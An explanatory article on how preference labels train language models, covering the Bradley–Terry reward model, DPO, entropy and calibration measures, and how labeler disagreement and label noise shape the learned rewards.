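# How noise and disagreement in preference labels affect the decisiveness, calibration and randomness of trained models

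## How comparisons between answers train a model

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. A labeler, either a person or another AI system, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better as a preference label. Training on many of these labels makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that labelers preferred. Labels often conflict because labelers make mistakes or want different things, but a single model is trained on all of them. The model may answer firmly, choose an answer at random, or hedge when it gets a question that divided its labelers.

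*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method into modern deep learning with experiments on simulated robots and video games. The researchers showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip better fitted a short description of the task. When a contractor marked two clips as equally good, the researchers recorded a label split evenly between them. They discarded pairs that a contractor could not compare.

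With language models, the comparisons are between answers instead of clips. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes preference tuning as one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The others are instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, used about a million preference pairs. Developers now combine these stages in many ways.

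### From a vote to a reward gap

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Please suggest a drink." Answer A suggests coffee and answer B suggests tea. Suppose 100 labelers compare the two and 70 prefer A. The preference split *p*, the share of labelers who prefer the first answer, is then 0.7.

To train on such votes, developers usually assume that each answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability of each vote. This assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

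$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

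Solving the formula for the difference gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the split. An even vote gives a reward gap of 0, a 70/30 vote gives 0.85, a 90/10 vote gives 2.20 and a 99/1 vote gives 4.60. The gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote was, though it is easy to misread as how much better coffee is than tea. A gap of 0.85 could come from seventy people who strongly prefer coffee and thirty who strongly prefer tea, or from a hundred people who all find coffee slightly better but pick the wrong button three times in ten.

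Nobody observes the rewards directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. For each preference label, training lowers the loss

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

In principle, the reward model can learn the 70% figure, even though the loss is computed from one label at a time and never includes that figure. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that losses of this type are lowest, on average over the data, exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. With 70 labels for coffee and 30 for tea, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 70%. A larger gap would raise the loss on the 30 tea labels by more than it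 would lower the loss on the 70 coffee labels.

### From the reward to the model's answers

The model that talks to users is a separate object. For any prompt it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and researchers call it the policy when they view it this way. The standard objective for training it is to maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

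$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, π the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, which is the model before preference tuning. The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy samples. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same answers, and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. If the reference policy suggests coffee and tea equally often, a policy that suggests coffee 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.08, and one that always suggests coffee has a divergence of 0.69. The coefficient β controls the size of the penalty on this divergence, so the reward dominates when β is small.

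*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective contains only reward and distance from the reference policy, and neither term directly targets the 70/30 split. Whether the solution comes near 70/30 depends on β and on the reference policy.

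The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Its loss for one label is

$$-\ln\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. The quantity *m* is the margin. It grows when training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference policy, by more than that of the other answer. Set beside the reward model's loss, this is the same expression with the margin in the place of the reward gap. At the start the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the margin is 0 and every label costs ln 2, or 0.69. After that, each coffee label pushes the margin between the two answers one way and each tea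 label pushes it back. Lambert reports that DPO comes out slightly behind reinforcement learning in several comparisons, and that developers of leading models still use it widely because it is so much simpler to run.

### Measuring spread and calibration

Output entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over answers:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log_2 \pi(y\mid x)$$

A policy that suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time has an entropy of 0.88 bits. At 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and if the policy always suggests coffee, it is 0.

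Computing the entropy requires deciding what counts as a different answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Their method samples ten answers, groups those that imply one another, and computes the entropy over the groups. When they used entropy to predict which answers were wrong, entropy over meanings was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, against 69% for entropy over wordings. Meanings are the right unit for measuring disagreement, because a model can suggest coffee in fifty different wordings without ever suggesting tea.

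Decisiveness is the share of its probability that a policy puts on one answer, so it is high when entropy is low. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) instead uses "decisiveness" to mean how firmly an answer is worded. The drink example will show that the two are separate.

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. In the illustration that Guo and colleagues give, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should turn out correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *n* predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the distance between accuracy and confidence:

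$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Its accuracy is 0.7 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

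The weights account for differences in group size, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that they make the result more stable. Confidence scores can be useless even when ECE is low. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that gives every answer a confidence score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

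Disagreement among labelers causes a worse problem, because "accuracy" then has no obvious meaning. Suppose 100 questions each split labelers 70/30, and a model reports 70% for the majority answer every time. Scored against the majority vote, the model is right on all 100, so its confidence of 0.7 is 0.3 too low. Scored against the vote of one labeler picked at random, it is right about 70 times and is perfectly calibrated. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this happens with real data. They used sentence pairs that 100 people had each given one of three labels, and scored a hypothetical classifier that predicts the vote shares exactly. Its ECE against the majority label was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

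Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted shares with the human shares by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The distance between a 70/30 split and a 100/0 split, for example, is 0.3. The choice of measure changes the conclusions. A standard correction that rescales confidence cut the ordinary classifier's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Calling a model "calibrated" on contested questions is therefore incomplete without specifying what it is calibrated to.

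### Four things a 70/30 split can become

In the drink question, 70 labelers preferred coffee and 30 preferred tea. After training, the model could behave in at least four ways, and researchers have used words like "uncertain" and "diverse" for several of them.

| What the model does | 100 samples | Entropy over meanings | What a user can learn from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggests coffee | 100 coffee | 0 bits | Nothing about the split |
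| Suggests coffee in 70% of samples | About 70 coffee, 30 tea | 0.88 bits | Nothing about the split |
| Always writes that tastes differ | 100 hedged answers | 0 bits | That people disagree |
| Always reports that 70% prefer coffee | 100 reports of the figure | 0 bits | The size of the split |

A model that always suggests coffee and a model that always writes that tastes differ both have zero entropy, because their answers never vary. Hedged wording is a property of a text, while randomness is a property of the distribution from which the text is sampled, so neither is evidence for the other. Yona and colleagues similarly distinguish linguistic uncertainty, the doubt a model expresses in words, from intrinsic uncertainty, its tendency to give conflicting answers when sampled repeatedly. They argue that the two should match, so that a user who reads "I am uncertain" can expect that the model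 might answer differently if asked again. This rule is sensible for questions of fact, but "tastes differ" is a different kind of hedge, a claim about people that can be correct even if the model gives it every time.

The hedge is a third answer, C, so labels that compare coffee with tea contain no direct information about it. Training can favor C only if some labels compare it with other answers or the reward model happens to generalize in its favor.

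A model can also state a percentage accurately without sampling answers at that percentage. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The probabilities that the models assigned to heads and tails were far from the bias in the prompt, even though the same models could state it accurately in words. Opinion surveys showed the same pattern. When GPT-4 wrote out the distribution of a group's answers, its average total variation distance from the real distribution was 0.229. The probabilities it assigned directly to the answer options were 0.550 away, worse than the 0.363 from treating all options as equally likely. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models still describe a population more accurately than they imitate it. Models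 built specifically to simulate human behavior tend to show the reverse.

The best behavior depends on the use. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model Overton-pluralistic, after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion, if it lays out every reasonable view in its answer, and distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a population would. Matching the population suits a simulated survey but is a poor fit for factual questions. As Rafailov and colleagues remark, a misconception that half of people hold should not turn up in half of a model's answers. Laying out every view creates false balance when one of the views has little evidence behind it.

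In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat these as separate targets that need separate evidence. They warn in particular against reading high entropy as success, since a spread of answers can reflect real disagreement among people or only a model's ignorance. Low entropy is also ambiguous, because a population that agrees should produce a concentrated distribution.

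In the training data for the drink question, 70 labels favor one answer and 30 favor the other. Which of these behaviors does that split produce, and why?

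## Slips, near-ties and real disagreement among labelers

The 70/30 split in favor of coffee could have several causes. Some labels are slips: a labeler prefers coffee but clicks on tea, or skims an answer and misses a mistake in it. The flip rate ε is the probability that a label is wrong in this way. Other labels come from near-ties, where a labeler leans slightly toward one answer and would choose differently on another day. In stable disagreement, labelers want different things, and each would choose the same way every time.

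The Bradley–Terry model suits near-ties because choices in it become less predictable as the reward gap shrinks, but a misclick can happen whatever the size of the gap.

The same person can judge the same pair of answers differently on different days. In a small experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Near-ties would produce this pattern, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Some mismatches may also have been moves to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than reversals.

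Day-to-day variation averages out over many labels only if it has no common direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push many labelers' judgements the same way, and collecting more labels under those conditions would not remove the shift. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

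A labeler may also have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Converse (1964), who found that people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One labeler scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

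The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Constructed preferences resemble near-ties. Another four cases looked like measurement failures. In one of these, a labeler gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt. The last case was a real but unsettled view. These shares are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are overall, because they cover only inconsistent scores and because the researchers used the blandness of the content to identify non-attitudes. A 15-point change in a score also may not change which of two answers a person would choose.

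### How often labelers agree

Developers usually measure disagreement with an agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which two judges pick the same answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment with four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

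When labelers choose between two answers, random guessing gives 50% agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) covers comparisons of summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, covers answers to many kinds of instruction. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) checked human and AI labelers against domain experts. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, experienced workers compared work from their own occupations. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people judged 150 pairs and were unanimous on 77, so two of them agreed 68% of the time on average.

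| Source | Whose choices match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired labelers with each other | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who supplied the training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | A separate group of labelers, with each other | 77.3% |
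| Yan and colleagues | Human labelers with domain experts | About 70% |
| Yan and colleagues | AI labelers with domain experts | About 64% |
| *GDPval* | Occupational experts with each other; a tie against a preference counts half | 70.8% |
| *PADMÉ* | Any two of three human raters | 68% |

Expertise and screening don't seem to raise these rates much. InstructGPT's training labelers had passed a screening test, yet the separate, unscreened group agreed slightly more often. The similarity of the two answers matters more. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same tuned model, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Likewise, the experts in *GDPval* agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's. Preference tuning often uses pairs from a single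 model, which are harder to agree on.

Agreement among the summarization researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. This suggests that many disagreements came from misreadings or overlooked details, though the researchers may also have deferred to one another.

An average rate does not reveal how the conflict is spread over pairs. At a preference split of *p*, two labelers picked at random agree with probability

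$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If labelers split 70/30 on a pair of responses, two labelers chosen at random will agree 58% of the time. An average agreement rate of 73% could mean that labelers split 84/16 on every pair, or that they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

A newer approach estimates noise with software. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The program will also flag honest labels where people's tastes are hard to predict from the text, so a flag does not confirm a slip. A figure near 50% may only mean that the classifier could hardly predict the labels.

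### What labelers disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined disagreements between labelers. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, who chose an answer or a tie and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of 1 between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as significant.

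A pair counted as diverging if its labelers disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them gave ties or slight preferences. Many of the pairs excluded this way are probably near-ties. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Labelers expressed significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement.

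Slips alone can make labels conflict often, so frequencies like these do not show that people want different things. If 10% of labels were slips and nothing else caused conflict, four labels would conflict on 34% of pairs and three labels on 27%, ignoring ties and preference strength.

To find the causes, the researchers read the answers in 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten categories. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset into these categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

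| Class | Category | What the labelers disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
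| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | Whether an answer has a fault, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

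One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's qualities, while the other displayed a command prompt as if it were the server.

Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than labeling mistakes. Yet reward models and AI judges favor one answer about as firmly when labelers disagree as when they agree.

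Their evidence makes it hard to dismiss dissent as carelessness, but it is weaker evidence that labelers would make the same choice again. The researchers assigned the categories by reading the pairs themselves, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Almost any two answers differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a misclick could easily be categorized as verbosity. A labeler who preferred the 53-word answer might also choose the long one if asked again a few days later. Testing this would require repeated judgements from the same people, which the study did not use.

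### Why the vote count cannot reveal its cause

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that collecting more of the usual votes, which are anonymous forced choices, cannot settle the question. In these votes, each labeler must pick one of two answers, and the record does not show which labels came from the same person.

In their model, every labeler has a tendency *m* between −1 and 1. A person at 1 always chooses coffee, a person at −1 always chooses tea, and a person at 0 is equally likely to choose either. The average of *m* over all labelers is μ. Its variance, τ, measures persistent disagreement between people. A third quantity, α, is the share of responses with no preference behind them, and the model assumes that a labeler in this position tosses a fair coin. The probability of a vote for coffee is then

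$$P(\text{coffee}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

A 70/30 vote therefore fixes μ at 0.4. The other two quantities can take any nonnegative values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

With μ at 0.4, the share without a preference could be anything from zero to 60%. Persistent disagreement could be zero, or as high as 0.84 if everyone has a preference. Four very different groups of labelers fit the same vote:

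| The 100 labelers | Expected vote | Two different people disagree | One person contradicts their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer coffee, and 30% of labels are slips | 70/30 | 42% | 42% |
| All lean toward coffee and choose it 70% of the time | 70/30 | 42% | 42% |
| 70 always choose coffee and 30 always choose tea | 70/30 | 42% | 0% |
| 40 always choose coffee and 60 have no preference | 70/30 | 42% | 30% |

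The last column shows why repeated labels from the same person help. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the rate at which two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the rate at which one person contradicts an earlier label. For the group with fixed tastes, this gives 2 × (0.42 − 0) = 0.84. For the two groups in which everyone favors coffee, it gives 0. Both rates must come from the same pairs, so the 68% consistency in the memory experiment can't simply be set against the agreement rates of other datasets. A "no preference" button measures α directly, and with both additions the data determine all three quantities.

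Asking a labeler to judge the same pair again cannot separate slips from near-ties, because both make the labeler inconsistent. Strength ratings could help. Near-ties should cluster on pairs where people rate one response only slightly better, whereas misclicks should also appear on lopsided pairs. Repeated judgments can also make a misunderstanding look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both could be consistent while answering different questions, and clearer instructions would then be the remedy.

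Getting a precise answer for a single question takes many labels. Suppose a developer wants to know, with 95% confidence, whether τ and α lie above or below some threshold, and both are at least 0.2 away from it. The proven guarantee requires about 3,800 repeated pairs of labels and 15,300 single votes. In simulations, 512 single votes and at most 64 labels of each additional kind were enough. Since real datasets have a handful of votes per pair at best, developers can more realistically estimate the causes for whole types of prompt by having people relabel a small sample.

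Even detecting a split requires several labelers per pair. The summarization project usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. Where it collected three, the majority label matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. Independent slips would explain this well, since a 17% flip rate for each labeler and researcher would produce agreement rates of 78% and 72%. Stable disagreement, with 83% of people preferring one answer in each pair, would produce the same rates, so the improvement does not show that the outvoted labels were wrong.

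### Whether to outvote or represent the minority

How the developer should treat the 30 tea votes depends on what caused them and on why the developer asked people to vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, labelers stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. They are supposed to choose as the designers would, so disagreement counts as error and a majority vote makes sense. A majority vote also makes sense when labelers give evidence about a fact. If 11 people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92% of the time.

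Labelers can also give evidence about what a community thinks. The 70/30 split is then what the developer wants to know, and keeping only the majority label discards it. When labelers have authority, they act as a representative sample of the public with some right to decide how the model behaves. Majority rule is a common way to settle such decisions, partly because people who lose one vote can win another. That reason is weak if the same 30% of people lose every time, which nobody can check when labels are anonymous.

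People who want models to represent disagreement can cite the taxonomy, in which most conflicts are over matters where neither side is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a developer should first establish that the minority has a preference. If the people who voted for tea chose at random, a model that suggests tea 30% of the time is reproducing that randomness. But they accept that someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on.

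Discarding doubtful labels also has drawbacks. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of labelers rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this change improves reward models. In the summarization project, low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

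Outvoting and proportional representation are both poor choices for many of the conflicts in the taxonomy. A user who wants a short answer gains little from a 30% chance of getting one, and would be better served by a model that adapts to individual users. An underspecified prompt may call for a clarifying question. Saravanan and colleagues propose a similar decision rule: ask for more information when many people have no preference, personalize when disagreement persists, and otherwise treat the conflict as noise. Coyne recommends splitting the labeling task into dimensions and choosing a role for labelers on each. A developer could then outvote dissent about accuracy but preserve dissent about tone.

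The standard reward-model loss gives every label the same weight, whether the labeler misclicked, picked at random between two near-equal responses, or firmly preferred one of them.

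## What noisy labels do to the learned reward

Noisy labels usually shrink the gap between the learned rewards for coffee and tea. How much the gap shrinks, and whether coffee keeps the higher reward, depends on how the noise arises and how many labels there are.

### Two kinds of noise shrink gaps differently

With a preference split of *p* and a flip rate of ε, a recorded vote for the first answer is either a correct label from someone who prefers it or a flipped label from someone who doesn't. The observed split is

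$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With enough labels for the pair, the fitted gap is the log-odds of this observed split, $\ln\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$. At a flip rate of 0.2, a 90/10 split becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A 60/40 split becomes 0.56, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. Even a unanimous vote becomes 80/20, so no pair's log-odds can exceed ln 4, or 1.39, at this flip rate.

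Near-ties produce noise that grows as the answers get closer. The usual way to model this is to divide the reward gap by a labeler "temperature" γ:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\gamma}\right)$$

When the temperature γ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and as γ rises, labelers' choices approach coin tosses. A reward model that assumes γ = 1 will learn reward gaps equal to the true gaps divided by the true γ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the temperature lowers labelers' accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

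| True split | True gap | Fitted gap with 20% flips | Fitted gap with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 2.30 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 6.91 | 1.38 | 3.45 |

The two models nearly agree on close pairs but differ on lopsided ones. Flips multiply small gaps by about 1 − 2ε, here 0.6, and shrink large gaps much more. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes noise concentrated on close pairs as the more realistic kind. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) included both kinds in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for training simulated robots from comparisons. One simulated labeler always identified the better clip but flipped 10% of the labels, while another followed the Bradley–Terry model. The two training algorithms they tested often did poorly with either labeler.

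Temperature doesn't change the ratios between reward gaps, so a developer who knew γ could undo its effect by rescaling the reward. But the developer can't infer γ from choices alone. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when some labelers strongly preferred an answer in the HelpSteer3 dataset, another labeler was more likely to agree with them. Strong preferences could indicate large reward gaps or prompts on which labelers are less noisy, and the data fit both explanations.

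Rescaling can't undo flips, because flipped labels generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. Reward gaps add up, so A leads C by 4.39 and should win 98.8% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped, the observed shares are 74% for A over B, 74% for B over C and 79% for A over C. Rewards that fit the first two shares would predict 89% for the third. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the rewards with the lowest loss predict 69%, 69% and 84%. The fitted gap between A and C is then 1.64, which is above the ceiling of 1.39, because that ceiling holds only for a pair that the model fits separately from the others.

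This misfit lets researchers estimate a flip rate from labels, if they assume that the Bradley–Terry model would otherwise hold. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates it from comparisons held back from reward training, because the training labels would give too low a rate. The estimate also requires assuming that ε is below one half, because a flip rate of 0.2 with one set of rewards predicts the same labels as a flip rate of 0.8 with the sign of every reward reversed.

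Estimates of label noise can mistake differences in taste for errors. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated average labeler reliability at 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores would correspond to flip rates of 35% and 38%, but Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement in the same two datasets to taste. A method that assumes each pair has one correct answer will count a labeler with consistent minority tastes as unreliable.

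### When the order of answers survives

Subtracting one half from the observed split gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive and the answer that most labelers prefer still gets most of the labels. At one half, the labels carry no information, and above it, most labels favor the wrong answer.

A labeler who is usually wrong is more useful than one who guesses, provided the developer can tell them apart, because the first labeler's answers can be reversed. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, replaced the single temperature shared by all labelers with a trust weight for each one. Training could make a weight negative, which reversed that person's labels. The model fits the labels equally well if every reward and every trust weight changes sign, so the method needs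 a majority of reliable labelers to determine the correct sign. In simulations with such a majority, it chose the correct sign about 99% of the time.

Preserving the order takes more data when labels are noisy. With 20% flips, the distance from an even vote falls to 60% of its true value, and finding the majority on a close pair takes nearly three times as many labels. With 40% flips, it takes about 25 times as many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested a milder version of this with 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. The trend found with clean labels persisted, though the paper's theory predicts it for noisy labels only with more comparisons.

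*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two properties of loss functions to examine whether a different loss could better protect the order of the rewards. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimizing it on unlimited data gives the higher reward to whichever answer most labels favor. The standard logistic loss has this property, so a sufficiently flexible model trained with it on unlimited data orders the answers correctly despite uniform label flips.

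The second property is symmetry. Let *z* be the reward gap in favor of the answer that the labeler preferred. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(*z*) + ℓ(−*z*) equals a constant *K*. When a share ε of labels are flipped, the expected loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

Flips only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so a reward model that has a lower expected loss than another on clean labels also has a lower one on labels with flips. This holds even when neither model can fit every pair, as in the example with A, B and C, where minimizing the logistic loss led to a compromise.

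Symmetric losses do not recover the size of the reward gap *z* between two responses. For a pair with split *p*, the expected symmetric loss is (2*p* − 1)ℓ(*z*) plus a constant, so any majority makes the same value of *z* optimal. Nishimori and colleagues tested the symmetric loss ℓ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^*z*), which keeps falling as the gap grows. Its minimum therefore lies at an infinite gap for a 51/49 pair, just as for a 99/1 pair. They acknowledge that symmetric losses preserve rankings but not reward sizes. A ranking is enough for their purpose, which is to find a policy that beats the reference policy. Losing the gap size is a serious drawback for tracking disagreement, however, because the learned reward no longer distinguishes a divided vote from a near-unanimous one.

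They tried the losses on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, with labels that tended to favor the larger digit. Flipping 20% of the labels cut the logistic loss's accuracy on new pairs from 89.8% to 73.9%, while the symmetric loss above fell only from 91.2% to 85.6%. With 40% flipped, the logistic loss reached 58.3% and the symmetric loss 68.8%. With unlimited data, the logistic loss should in theory also find the right order at both flip rates, but these models trained on the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times.

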